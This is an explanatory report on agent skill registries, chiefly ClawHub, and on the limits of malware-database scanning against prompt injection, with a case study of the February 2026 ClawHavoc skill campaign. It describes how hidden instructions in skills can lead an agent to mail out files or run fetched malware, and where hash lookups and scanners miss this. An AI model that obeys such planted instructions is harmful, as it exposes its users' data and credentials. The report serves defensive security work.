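# Scanning AI agent extensions with malware databases, and its limits against prompt injection

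## Agent extensions, malware databases and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, read and write files, and send messages. An agent extension is an add-on that lets an agent do a new task or connects it to a new service. One widespread kind is the skill, a folder of written instructions and sometimes scripts. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, launched skills in October 2025 and made the format an open standard that December. By October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), more than 70 agent platforms had adopted the standard, authors had published 1 million skills, and installations had reached nearly 280 million.

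Many users install skills from a registry, a public catalogue of packages that other people have uploaded. ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026. Since February 2026, ClawHub has checked its skills with VirusTotal, a service that collects antivirus verdicts on files. Most of a skill is prose, but antivirus products were developed around scanning programs.

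### What a skill contains

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires a single file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a short header that gives a name and a description, and everything after the header is free text. A small, harmless skill might look like this:

```
---
name: meeting-notes
description: Turns rough meeting notes into a summary with a task
  list. Use when the user wants to tidy up notes from a meeting.
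---

1. Read the notes file that the user names.
2. Write a half-page summary. Put decisions first.
3. List every task with its owner and its due date.
4. Run scripts/check_dates.py to catch due dates on a weekend.
5. Save the result as summary.md next to the original notes.
```

The script in step 4 would sit in a subfolder next to SKILL.md. Authors can also add reference documents, templates or images.

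An agent loads a skill in stages. At startup it loads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a request seems to fit a description, the agent loads all of SKILL.md into its context, the text the model works from. It opens scripts and reference files only when a step needs them.

Most skills include no code files. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study from the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, collected the latest versions of 67,453 public skills. About a fifth included any file besides SKILL.md, and 10.06% included code. Skills lead to code running more often than that figure suggests, because their instructions can also contain commands for the agent to type. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) searched the text of 64,324 ClawHub skills for sensitive capabilities and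 found signs of shell commands (commands typed straight to the operating system) in 58% of them.

Besides skills, agents can be extended with plug-ins and MCP servers. A plug-in is code that runs inside the agent's own software, and it can include skills. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* advises users to treat plug-ins as trusted code and to install them only from sources they trust. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 active public servers in December 2025. These servers describe their tools in ordinary language, and Koc and colleagues point out that agents may treat the descriptions as instructions. Hostile text is therefore a concern for MCP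 servers as well as for skills.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent follows a skill with whatever permissions the agent already has, and for a personal agent those can be very broad. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the agent can run arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, use the network, and message anyone on the channels its user has connected. By default it runs commands on the host machine without asking for approval, a deliberate choice for setups with one trusted user. The user has to switch on sandboxing, which confines the agent's commands to an isolated environment.

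The meeting-notes skill needs one text file, but on the default settings, an agent following it could open any file that the agent's own account can open. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that every installed skill also inherits the access granted by any GitHub or cloud provider token the agent holds, and that most deployments have no permission boundary for individual skills. The skill format has a permission field, allowed-tools, but it is experimental and approves tools in advance.

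Xiong and Zhang observe that the same skill text can carry different capabilities on different machines, since the host decides what the agent may do. This complicates inspection at the registry, where an inspector can read the text but has to guess what the host will allow.

### Why registries turned to scanners

OpenClaw's documentation page *Skills* tells users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them. Reading every skill in a registry was already unrealistic by the first days of February 2026, when *Technical Report*, a study from the security company Snyk (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), analysed 3,984 skills and called manual security review infeasible. That same week OpenClaw announced its partnership with VirusTotal, citing the access that skills have to a user's tools and data, and documented attempts to exploit agent platforms.

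ClawHub then grew far beyond that size. Xiong and Zhang counted 33,399 listings on 20 March, 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July. In the June snapshot, 77.86% of listings had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had a comment, while 99.51% carried at least one automated review status. For most skills on ClawHub, a scanner's status is the only public sign that anything has examined them. Stars and comments are a poor measure of human review, because people can study a skill closely without leaving either, or star it without opening the file. The share of listings with a scanner status doesn't show how accurate the scanners are, and they frequently disagree with one another.

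Among the listings without a star or comment, 42,160 contained text suggesting at least one sensitive capability, such as network access or the use of credentials. This wording doesn't show that the skills do anything wrong, but it means a reviewer couldn't safely skip them.

### What a malware database holds

A malware database stores known files and web addresses with past verdicts on them. The main example is VirusTotal, where anyone can submit a file or an address. The service passes it to more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists, according to VirusTotal's *How it works*. A file's record lists which antivirus products, called engines, flagged it and the label each one gave (often the name of a malware family), along with technical details and user comments. VirusTotal keeps these analyses, so anyone who has a file's hash can retrieve the existing report without submitting the file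 again, as Wazuh's *What is VirusTotal* describes.

The records change over time. VirusTotal shares submissions with the engines' makers, who use them to improve their products, and it loads new detection rules as those companies release them. The same file may have no detections on Monday and a dozen by Friday.

There are four quite different ways to judge a file, and a phrase like "scanned by VirusTotal" can cover any of them.

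An exact hash match is the narrowest check. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's exact bytes; SHA-256, the function ClawHub uses, always produces 64 characters. Identical files have the same hash, but removing one full stop from step 2 of the meeting-notes skill produces a completely different one. A hash lookup is therefore fast and almost never matches the wrong file, but it can recognise only files that somebody has submitted before. New files normally return "not found", so that result is no evidence that a file is safe.

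A signature is a pattern of bytes or text that analysts have found in known malware. An engine searches for the pattern inside a file, so one signature can catch many variants whose hashes all differ. But analysts must first have studied a related sample, and the pattern must be distinctive enough not to appear in innocent files.

Reputation is what is already on record about a file, web address or publisher, not what a fresh inspection finds. VirusTotal includes a reputation entry in its reports on web addresses. When a contributing company blocklists an address, the verdict users see changes immediately. An address set up yesterday has no record, so a scanner that looks only for bad reputation will let it through.

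Behavioural analysis is an attempt to establish what a file does. The direct method is to run the file in a sandbox and log what it opens, changes and contacts. The indirect method is to read the file and predict what it would do. VirusTotal's Code Insight uses the indirect method. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads the entire skill, starting from SKILL.md and including the scripts and resources that it mentions (VirusTotal, 2026). Behavioural analysis needs no earlier record of the file, so it is the most promising of the four methods for a new skill. ClawHub uses Code Insight together with a hash lookup.

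Analyzing a skill's text can only predict what an agent will do with it. Koc and colleagues note that confirming the behavior generally takes a sandboxed run, and that none of the three scanners in their study fully observes that stage. Sandboxed runs are also harder to arrange for skills than for programs. A script does much the same thing each time it runs, but a SKILL.md file has no effect until a model reads it, and what happens next depends on the model, the user's request and the machine.

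### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text written to make an agent act against its user's wishes, placed in content the agent reads. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains a line telling AI agents to email the user's files to an outside address. The model receives the request and the page as one stream of text, and it may mistake the planted line for part of its task. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* lists search results, emails, attachments and pasted logs as carriers, so an attacker doesn't need to message the agent directly. OpenClaw puts markers around outside content to show that it is untrusted, which helps, but the protection still depends on the model treating the content that way.

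The success rate of such attacks depends heavily on the attacker. The same OpenClaw page cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios, where attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user, so these rates exclude harmful actions the agent didn't hide. The page also cites published success rates above 80% against state-of-the-art defences when human attackers adapt to them.

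An agent could in principle disregard every order it finds in a web page, where orders to the agent are out of place. It can't do that with a skill, because the user installed the skill to have its instructions followed. Koc and colleagues describe a skill as "content the agent is expected to trust, follow, and reuse". The useful test is whether an instruction serves the skill's declared purpose, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly define prompt injection in skills as hidden or deceptive instructions outside the stated purpose. "Send the finished text to this address" is routine in a skill for mailing newsletters, but it would be theft in meeting-notes if the user had never seen the address. The wording can be identical in both skills, so a signature can't distinguish them. OpenClaw acknowledged this limit when it announced the scanning, warning that a carefully written injection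 "won't show up in a threat database".

### Three places where harm can sit

The payload is the part of an attack that does the damage. In a skill, it can be in the bundled code, in a file that the skill fetches from elsewhere, or in the instructions themselves. These three locations closely match the categories of finding that Snyk's researchers rate as critical: malicious code, suspicious downloads and prompt injection.

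The bundled script check_dates.py could check dates and also copy the user's saved passwords. The registry has the file, so it can hash it, search it for signatures and analyse its behaviour. Companies built antivirus engines for this situation.

When a file is fetched separately, the upload contains only a link or a download command. VirusTotal observed in February 2026 that many skills come with setup steps, such as pasting a line into a terminal or downloading and running a program, and that users have learned to trust such steps. The skill's hash covers the text of the link but not the program it leads to, which whoever controls the address can replace at any time. A scanner has to either follow the link or rely on the address's reputation.

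An extension with harmful instructions may not involve any malicious program. An extra step in the meeting-notes extension could have the agent send the notes to a stranger, using the ordinary mail tool its user had set up. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this "natural language malware" and note that writing it takes no deep technical knowledge.

Real attacks often combine malicious code with prompt injection. The Snyk team confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, and its detectors found malicious code patterns and suspicious downloads in all of them and prompt injection in 91%. According to the researchers, the injected text prepares the agent to accept code that a person would normally reject. An engine that recognises the code can stop such an attack without interpreting the text. But the team found the 76 by checking skills that its own detectors had flagged, so the figures can't be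 used to estimate how many skills cause harm through their instructions alone.

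## How ClawHub checks a skill: hash, lookup, upload and daily re-scan

The pipeline that OpenClaw announced on 7 February 2026 has seven steps:

1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into a ZIP archive, the bundle, and adds a small file of its own, `_meta.json`, with publisher information and version history.
2. It computes a SHA-256 hash of the whole bundle.
3. It looks the hash up in VirusTotal's database.
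4. If VirusTotal has no record of the bundle, or has a record without a Code Insight verdict, ClawHub uploads the bundle for a fresh scan.
5. Code Insight, VirusTotal's language-model analysis, reads the skill and gives a verdict.
6. ClawHub approves a benign skill automatically, puts a warning on a suspicious one, and blocks downloads of a malicious one.
7. Once a day, ClawHub re-scans every active skill.

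The Hacker News (2026) summarizes the middle steps as a search for a matching hash, followed by an upload if there is no match. ClawHub also uploads the skill if the match has only antivirus results, because step 6 depends on a verdict from the language model.

In the February design, a skill was already public while the scan ran. ClawHub now withholds new releases until its own checks finish, and VirusTotal has a much smaller role in the documented process.

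### Why the packaging must be deterministic

A skill is a folder, so ClawHub first has to pack it into a single file that it can hash. If someone uses an ordinary ZIP program to pack meeting-notes today and a fresh copy of the folder tomorrow, the two archives can have different bytes even though the skill hasn't changed. The program records each file's modification time, and its output also depends on the compression settings and the order in which it adds the files.

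Deterministic packaging removes these accidental differences. ClawHub uses consistent compression and timestamps, so the same contents always produce the same archive. Otherwise, repacking an unchanged skill for a re-scan could produce a new hash, and the lookup would miss the record from ClawHub's earlier upload.

Even a one-second difference in a timestamp would be enough. SHA-256 works through its input in blocks of 64 bytes and scrambles each block over 64 rounds, so a change anywhere spreads through the whole result. Programmers often test it with a sentence that uses every letter of the alphabet, with and without the final full stop:

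```
The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog
d7a8fbb307d7809469ca9abcb0082e4f8d5651e46d3cdb762d02d0bf37c9e592

The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog.
ef537f25c895bfa782526529a9b63d97aa631564d5d789c2b765448c8635fb6c
```

These two hashes have the same character in only one of their 64 positions. Two random hashes would agree in about four. Nothing in the values reveals that the inputs are nearly identical, so a hash lookup can't find near matches. (Anyone repeating the test has to avoid adding a line break after the sentence, which would give a third, unrelated hash.)

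### What a bundle hash can match

The hash in step 2 also covers `_meta.json`. If that file names the publisher, as OpenClaw announced, an exact copy of meeting-notes published from another account gets a new hash, and VirusTotal has no record of it. A new version number has the same effect within one account. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, setting a skill's categories from the command line creates a new version even if no file has changed.

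The current contents of `_meta.json` are somewhat uncertain. OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, in its November 2026 version, mentions an original `_meta.json` of 83 bytes for one version of a skill. That is enough for a short name and a version number, but hardly for a version history. If the file leaves out the publisher, two accounts could produce the same hash by publishing identical files under the same name and version. Outsiders can't always check this by hashing a download, because the public ZIP can differ from the one VirusTotal received, as OpenClaw notes for an archive it uses in testing.

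Under the announced design, though, the lookup will rarely recognise a malicious skill on its first upload, even if the skill is an exact copy of one that ClawHub blocked the day before. The lookup works more like a cache, finding bundles that ClawHub has already submitted so that they don't have to be uploaded and analysed again.

Known malicious code can still be caught after the upload. ClawHub's lookup treats the bundle as one object, so packaging a known script with new files gives the bundle a different hash. But Koc and colleagues note that the antivirus engines in VirusTotal generally scan all the files inside a container. If check_dates.py were a known password stealer, an engine could match that script whatever the bundle's hash was.

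A verdict is also useful only if the user receives the same file that the scanners examined. OSV's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026), a vulnerability advisory from April, records that OpenClaw didn't enforce integrity checks on packages downloaded from ClawHub, and rates the flaw as high severity (7.1 out of 10). Without such a check, a user could receive a tampered package under the original's clean verdict. The registry's hash could prevent this only if the user's software checks the downloaded file against it.

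### How Code Insight reaches a verdict

VirusTotal designed Code Insight to summarise what a skill does from a security perspective, regardless of what the skill claims to do. The analysis covers whether the skill downloads and runs outside code, accesses sensitive data, uses the network, or contains instructions that could push an agent into unsafe behaviour. Looking for such instructions is the closest the February pipeline comes to checking for prompt injection.

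The result is a paragraph with a verdict. ClawHub (2026) shows one for Clawhub Publish Security, a skill that searches a folder for passwords and phone numbers before its owner publishes it. According to VirusTotal's analysis, dated 7 May 2026, the script looks for text patterns and has no network activity, and the documentation contains no malicious instructions or prompt-injection attempts.

Reading the whole skill helps most when the bundle contains almost no code. In one February case, no antivirus engine flagged the ZIP, but Code Insight flagged a required setup step that told users to download and run a program from an untrusted source. A person who read SKILL.md carefully could have spotted this too, but Code Insight can check tens of thousands of skills this way.

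A "suspicious" verdict doesn't always mean the author is hostile. When VirusTotal described its first 3,016 or so analyses, it distinguished deliberately malicious skills from those with poor security, such as passwords written into the code or careless handling of user input. The results can also be confusing. On ClawHub's page *Skill Publish* (2026), VirusTotal praises the skill's emphasis on user approval but calls it suspicious because a name typed by the user might run as a shell command, while the status at the top of the page is "Pass", with zero findings.

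In its announcement, OpenClaw warned that a threat database won't contain a crafted prompt injection, and that a skill telling an agent in ordinary language to do harm won't trigger a virus signature. These warnings apply to the lookup and the antivirus engines. Code Insight might still detect such skills, but OpenClaw claimed only that it finds suspicious patterns "even in novel threats", and the announcement gave no detection rate. OpenClaw also told users that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe" and told publishers to expect some false positives.

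### What a daily re-scan can reveal

According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, each publication of a skill creates an immutable version record. If the author of meeting-notes edits step 2, ClawHub stores the result as a new version with a new hash and checks it as a new upload. The old version's files don't change, so they can't literally turn malicious, although OpenClaw says the daily re-scan is meant to detect a previously clean skill that "becomes malicious".

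A re-scan of an unchanged version therefore examines exactly what the previous scan examined. If the verdict is different, something outside the bundle has changed:

- An engine's maker has added a signature that matches one of the files.
- A web address in the skill has acquired a bad reputation.
- VirusTotal has changed the model behind Code Insight, or the instructions it works from.
- The same model has given a different answer on a second reading, as language models sometimes do.

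All of these except the last, which is noise, are good reasons to scan a skill again. But if someone replaces a program that the skill links to, the bundle stays the same, so a re-scan can easily miss the change.

OpenClaw's announcement does not specify whether ClawHub requests a new analysis each day or retrieves the stored one. Under the rule in step 3, a bundle that already has a Code Insight verdict gets its result back immediately. If the re-scan follows the same rule, it would keep returning the first language-model verdict until somebody had VirusTotal analyse the bundle again. Users would then have less protection than the word "re-scan" suggests.

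Results could also be missing or out of date. In the snapshot that Koc and colleagues took on 31 May 2026, 65,640 of 67,453 skills (97.3%) had a usable VirusTotal status, 233 had a stale one and 1,580 had none. The paper also mentions an earlier period with a large queue of pending scans. In July, a live OpenClaw listing for a bundle of operations tools still carried a notice that its VirusTotal results were stale.

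### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which users can install or run a malicious package. For a package that passes its first scan, it has three parts:

**exposure window = D + R + U**

D is the time from publication until the database flags the file as malicious. R is the time from then until ClawHub's next re-scan. With one re-scan a day, R is between 0 and 24 hours, and it averages 12 if the database's verdict is equally likely to change at any hour. U is the time from the block until users have removed the copies they already installed.

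New downloads stop at the block, so they depend only on D and R. Suppose users download a malicious skill 20 times an hour, the database takes 48 hours to condemn it, and the next re-scan comes 12 hours later. ClawHub then serves 20 × (48 + 12) = 1,200 downloads before it blocks the skill. These are illustrative numbers, not measurements, but they make it possible to compare improvements:

| Case | D (hours) | R (hours) | Downloads before the block |
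|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Example above | 48 | 12 | 1,200 |
| Longest wait for the re-scan | 48 | 24 | 1,440 |
| Re-scan every hour, average wait | 48 | 0.5 | 970 |
| Database reacts twice as fast | 24 | 12 | 720 |

Re-scanning every hour would require 24 times as many checks and prevent 230 of the 1,200 downloads. Halving the database's delay would prevent 480. So more frequent re-scans help only modestly when D is measured in days, as it is here. If D is only an hour or two, the daily schedule accounts for most of the wait, and more frequent checks would be well worth doing.

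D can also be close to zero, because the first scan can find malware that the engines already recognise. But a harmful instruction might never enter a malware database. D then has no set limit, and the skill stays available until a language-model review, a user report or a moderator catches it.

The formula is a simplification. Downloads rarely arrive at a steady rate, one person can download a skill several times, and some downloaded skills are never run. The database's verdict also rarely arrives all at once, since one engine may flag a file days before the others. OpenClaw didn't specify in its announcement how many detections are enough for a block.

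### The gate before publication

In February, OpenClaw told publishers that their skill "is published and the VT scan runs asynchronously". Because the scan ran in the background, users could be exposed to a skill before ClawHub had any result, even if it contained malware that the engines could readily detect.

By May 2026, ClawHub had moved its main check to before publication. Koc and colleagues describe a verification gate that a skill must pass before it enters the catalogue. ClawScan, ClawHub's own language-model review, combines the scanners' results with information about the skill's origin and moderation history into a single verdict. The May version of OpenClaw's *Publishing* likewise states that ClawHub kept new releases out of the normal install and download routes until review and verification had finished.

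In July, OpenClaw's *Publishing* said only that new releases "may" stay out of those routes until review finishes. The November version says that ClawHub stores each release as pending and keeps it out of search, installation and downloads until the security checks pass. ClawHub doesn't publish the release if the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out.

ClawHub's current documented rule is to scan a skill before publishing it. The evidence for this comes from OpenClaw, including the paper, whose lead author works at the OpenClaw Foundation, and it describes the intended process more than it tests it. The November rule is considerably safer than the February one because a scanner failure now keeps a skill off the registry, whereas before it left a public skill without a verdict. ClawHub also rejects any skill that contains compiled Python files, because one of its scanners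 can't inspect them.

VirusTotal lost influence as ClawHub's approval process developed. In February, a benign verdict from VirusTotal's Code Insight was enough for approval. ClawHub's *Security + Moderation*, from May, made that verdict advisory. The verdict could not hide a skill on its own, and new uploads stayed pending until ClawHub's own language-model review finished. Antivirus detections were still shown as evidence. ClawHub's static scanner, which searches the files for fixed patterns, could still block a skill immediately if it found a malicious signature, and ClawHub would then also hide everything else from the same publisher.

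A finished review also didn't always include VirusTotal's results. A public ClawHub audit page from May shows a completed risk analysis for one skill while the VirusTotal findings were still pending. In September, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* described VirusTotal as "telemetry" that adds to ClawHub's own analysis without replacing it. The November version of the page drops VirusTotal from the list of audit components, leaving NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner, Tencent's A.I.G scanner and ClawScan's risk analysis. The page gives no reason for the change. ClawHub may still query VirusTotal in the background, but the February announcement is no longer good evidence that it does.

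According to pkg.go.dev's *ClawScan* (2026), the open-source version of ClawScan can run several scanners, keep their raw results, and pass them to a judge that the operator chooses. This lets ClawHub replace one scanner without rebuilding the rest, so removing VirusTotal or bringing it back would be fairly easy.

The gate shortens the exposure window only for threats that its scanners can recognise at the time. It works on a scale of minutes. By default, OpenClaw's automated publishing workflow for plug-ins times out if a release hasn't become public within 30 minutes. In the example above, the database takes 48 hours to recognise the skill. Unless ClawScan or another scanner recognises it independently, the gate will let it through, and ClawHub will still serve 1,200 downloads if nothing else stops it.

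Checks after publication therefore still matter, but the current documentation is less clear about them. The November audit page doesn't mention a daily malware re-scan. OpenClaw says it runs a tool called Plugin Inspector nightly, but these runs cover only plug-ins, produce the same findings as the validation command authors run before publishing, and never block publication.

### What happens to installed copies

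Blocking a skill on ClawHub stops new downloads. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* tells users not to install a release that ClawHub has held, hidden, quarantined or revoked, unless its owner resolves the problem or moderators restore it. It doesn't mention users who have already installed the skill, and ClawHub's pages on publishing and security audits don't describe any step that deletes or disables their copies.

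OpenClaw records where each installed skill came from so that it can find updates. The same record could in principle support a warning or a recall. Without either, U depends on the user noticing that something is wrong, which could take months.

Because of this, U can easily be the longest part of the exposure window. If every download in the worked example becomes an installed copy and nobody removes one before the block, the average copy has been in place for 30 hours when ClawHub acts, for a total of 36,000 copy-hours. If users take another week to remove their copies, that adds 201,600 copy-hours, more than five times as many. These hours matter a great deal if the skill keeps a connection open to its author, but the number of installations matters more if it steals a password on its first run.

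Deleting a skill's folder doesn't always remove everything the skill added. In February 2026, VirusTotal described a skill whose installer also added text to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, files that OpenClaw loads at every start. That text could keep influencing the agent after the user had removed the skill.

### Designs that send only a hash

ClawHub's February pipeline uploaded whole bundles to VirusTotal. According to OpenClaw's announcement, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, only looks up file hashes in VirusTotal's database. This keeps the files' contents private, but the first person to encounter a new malicious file gets no warning.

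Privacy matters even more on a user's own machine, where an instruction file may contain private prompts or details of someone's work. In *VirusTotal Inside the Agent Loop* (April 2026), VirusTotal presented two plug-ins that check files on the user's machine. Both are community projects, not official VirusTotal products.

VT-sentinel, the plug-in for OpenClaw, watches the folders that the agent uses and scans files as they appear. It can quarantine known malicious files and block suspicious programs from running. ClawHub's *VT Sentinel* places SKILL.md, AGENTS.md and similar files in a category called SEMANTIC_RISK, meaning that the danger is in the instructions they contain. By default, the plug-in looks up only the hashes of these files and doesn't upload them. This is reasonable for privacy, but a hash lookup doesn't examine the text, so a newly written injection will normally come back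 as unknown.

The second plug-in, hermes-virustotal, hashes whatever an agent called Hermes writes through its file and code tools, and adds VirusTotal's verdict to what the agent sees. It automatically uploads compiled programs so that the security community can analyse possible new malware. It never automatically uploads scripts, source code, markdown or plain text, and it uploads archives only if the user opts in. A skill consisting of a SKILL.md file and a short script would therefore get no new analysis unless someone requested it.

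By default, the hermes-virustotal plug-in doesn't block anything outright. The user can switch on hard blocking, but it applies only to files whose exact hash VirusTotal has already flagged. If the plug-in can't reach VirusTotal, it lets the agent continue by default.

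## The February 2026 campaign: clean-looking skills that led to malware

In late January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub. OpenSourceMalware found no evidence that any security tool scanned the listings (*Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users*, 2026). Within days, a few accounts uploaded hundreds of skills that led users to password-stealing malware. The security company Koi (2026) named the campaign ClawHavoc. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, reports that early findings about such campaigns prompted ClawHub to add VirusTotal scanning.

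### The fake prerequisite

Most of the skills followed one template. They looked like professional tools, such as wallet trackers or YouTube summarisers, and sometimes had 500 to 700 lines of documentation. The attackers claimed, under a heading such as "Prerequisites", that the skill needed a helper program. They told Windows users to download an archive from GitHub and run the program inside it. They told Mac users to paste a command into the terminal, which downloaded a script that then downloaded and ran a program. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report from a Chinese antivirus company's response team, classes this as a form of ClickFix, a trick that became common in 2024. In a ClickFix attack, the attacker persuades the victim to run the harmful command, and so doesn't need a software flaw.

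The Mac program was an infostealer, malware that sends passwords and other valuable data to its operator. Koi and Antiy CERT identified it as Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. OpenSourceMalware thought its sample was probably a new strain of a different family, NovaStealer. Atomic Stealer takes browser passwords, chat logs, the keys that developers use to log in to other machines, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

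Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and Koi researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding. Of the 341, 335 belonged to the main campaign and three others used a similar fake login tool. In all 338, the malware was a separate download. Only the other three had harmful program code in the bundle itself, so a scanner that examined only bundled code would have missed 99% of the malicious skills Koi found.

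Two of those three were trading tools with a hidden backdoor. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) traces the backdoor in one of them through more than 460 lines of otherwise valid code. The backdoor opened as soon as an agent loaded the script, even if only to read the help message. The third was a weather tool that fetched the weather but also sent the user's AI service keys to an outside address.

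### From the first upload to the VirusTotal partnership

Koi's report names all 341 skills but gives no upload or removal dates. Most of the dates below come from OpenSourceMalware and Antiy CERT.

- 27 January: An account called aslaep123 publishes the first known malicious skill, a trading bot with a misspelled name, polymarket-traiding-bot. OpenSourceMalware counted 28 malicious skills by 29 January.
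- 31 January: Mass uploading begins. By 2 February, seven accounts have published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from the account hightower6eu.
- 1 February: Koi discloses the campaign. It also gives ClawHub the full list of skills to remove.
- 2 February: VirusTotal publishes its first analysis. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, has added a way for users to report skills.
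- 3 February: An advisory on GitHub states that people have removed the skills by hand.
- 5 February: Antiy CERT finds 60 malicious skills still available. VirusTotal publishes its second analysis.
- 7 February: OpenClaw announces the VirusTotal partnership, 11 days after the first upload.
- 16 February: Koi raises its count to 824 malicious skills, on a registry that has grown to more than 10,700.

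(The figures of 28 and 386 overlap. OpenSourceMalware's breakdown of the 386 includes skills that aslaep123 uploaded in January.)

Removal was slow even after researchers had identified the skills. Snyk (2026) found eight of its 76 confirmed malicious skills still on ClawHub on 5 February. The eight included polymarket-traiding-bot, base-agent and bybit-agent, which had been public since 27, 28 and 29 January respectively and are all on Koi's list. By then, polymarket-traiding-bot had been available for at least nine days, including about four after Koi's disclosure. Better detection wouldn't have shortened those four days, because the registry already had the names.

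By 3 February, about three days after the mass uploading began, OpenSourceMalware listed the main publisher, hightower6eu, as deleted from ClawHub. But it also found that most of the campaign's skills were still available in OpenClaw's public GitHub repository.

User reports were better suited to catching a single bad skill that many people had tried than to handling uploads on this scale. ClawHub automatically hid a skill after more than three people had reported it, and each user could have at most 20 active reports. Hiding hightower6eu's 354 skills this way would have taken 1,416 reports, from at least 71 users if none were cleared along the way.

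### Why the counts differ

| Source | Date of count | Malicious skills | What the count covers |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub |
| OpenSourceMalware | 3 February | 386 | Skills from seven accounts |
| Snyk | 5 February | 76 | Skills confirmed by hand, from a scan of 3,984 |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | 1,184 | ClawHub's history, including removed skills |
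| Koi | 16 February | 824 | A registry of more than 10,700 skills |

Antiy CERT's count of 1,184 skills is the highest because it includes skills that ClawHub had already removed. It is also the most useful for identifying who was responsible. Twelve accounts uploaded the skills, and two of them, hightower6eu with 677 and sakaen736jih with 390, accounted for 90%. Limiting how many skills a new account could publish would have slowed the campaign considerably without any scanning, at least until the attackers registered more accounts.

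Between Koi's two counts, the malicious share of the registry fell from 11.9% to about 7.7%. VirusTotal scanning started in between, but the drop isn't good evidence that the scanning worked. The registry nearly quadrupled in size over the same two weeks, and Koi's update doesn't separate skills uploaded before 7 February from later ones.

Download figures are even harder to interpret. OpenSourceMalware attributed almost 7,000 downloads to hightower6eu, and Antiy CERT counted 14,285 for the 60 skills still available on 5 February. But according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the attackers inflated download counts and ratings to place their skills above legitimate ones. Some real users also downloaded a skill but never followed the setup step, so the number of infected machines could be far below the number of downloads.

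Inflated download counts can still lead to real harm, since people often take popularity as a sign of safety. In *From magic to malware*, Meller (2026) describes opening what was then the most-downloaded skill on ClawHub, a Twitter tool, and finding that its "required dependency" led to malware.

### The publisher hightower6eu

By 2 February, VirusTotal's Code Insight had analysed 314 skills from hightower6eu and judged every one malicious. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes them as apparently harmless tools for cryptocurrency analysis, finance, social media and automatic updates. The setup steps for every skill included downloading and running outside code.

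Code Insight's record of 314 out of 314 is limited evidence of its accuracy, because it was mostly making the same judgement repeatedly. The publisher had uploaded many near-copies under slightly different names, including 28 versions of one auto-updater. OpenSourceMalware found that 341 of the account's skills sent Windows users to the same GitHub download. VirusTotal also didn't report how many harmless skills Code Insight had wrongly called malicious, so the result doesn't show how precise it was.

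VirusTotal's worked example is a skill called "Yahoo Finance", the case of the clean ZIP and the untrusted setup step mentioned earlier. Its analysts followed the chain from the package to the final programs:

1. They checked the ZIP. It contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it.
2. They read SKILL.md, which presented an outside program as mandatory on both Windows and macOS.
3. They followed the Windows link, extracted the program from the archive and submitted it. Several engines detected it as a trojan, a harmful program disguised as a useful one.
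4. They followed the Mac instructions through a disguised script to the final program. Sixteen engines detected that file.

Meller similarly retrieved the last file in the Twitter skill's chain and submitted it to VirusTotal, which identified it as Mac infostealing malware.

VirusTotal summed up the Yahoo Finance case as "The malware is the workflow." That describes the ZIP fairly, but the workflow ended in ordinary malware, which the engines detected with little trouble.

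### Checking a package and checking what it downloads

The database had a record for the Mac program, with 16 detections. But a registry lookup uses the hash of the Yahoo Finance package, which contains only the text that leads a user to the program, so the lookup can't find that record.

Uploading the skill package for a full scan doesn't solve the problem. Antivirus engines could have caught the malware if the attackers had bundled it, but the ZIP held only a text file and some metadata. The scan results were correct for the package's contents, but a user could easily have thought they applied to the whole installation.

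For this campaign, the victim's machine was a much better place for a hash lookup than the registry. M has to reach that machine before it can do any harm, and its own hash is available once it arrives. A lookup between the download and the first run would have matched the existing record. VirusTotal later took this approach in the two plug-ins it presented in April, with the stated aim to "put reputation where decisions happen".

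A hash lookup wouldn't have stopped every infection. The attackers used several versions of the Mac program, and Koi and OpenSourceMalware between them list three different hashes. Antiy CERT examined a version that first reached VirusTotal on the afternoon of 3 February, the fourth day of the mass uploading. Anyone who looked up its hash before then would have got "not found". Antiy CERT recorded 26 of 65 engines detecting the file, so signatures did work on new versions, but a user could get those verdicts only by having the whole file scanned.

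The check also has to keep the program from running until the verdict arrives. On a Mac, the attackers' script ran the program immediately after downloading it, so a warning a minute later would have come after the theft had begun. On Windows, the program was inside a password-protected archive, which automated scanners generally can't read, so a check had to wait until the user had extracted the program. The Hermes plug-in would miss a command that the user pastes into a separate terminal window.

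A registry could instead have followed each link, but locked archives and chains of scripts would have made that awkward.

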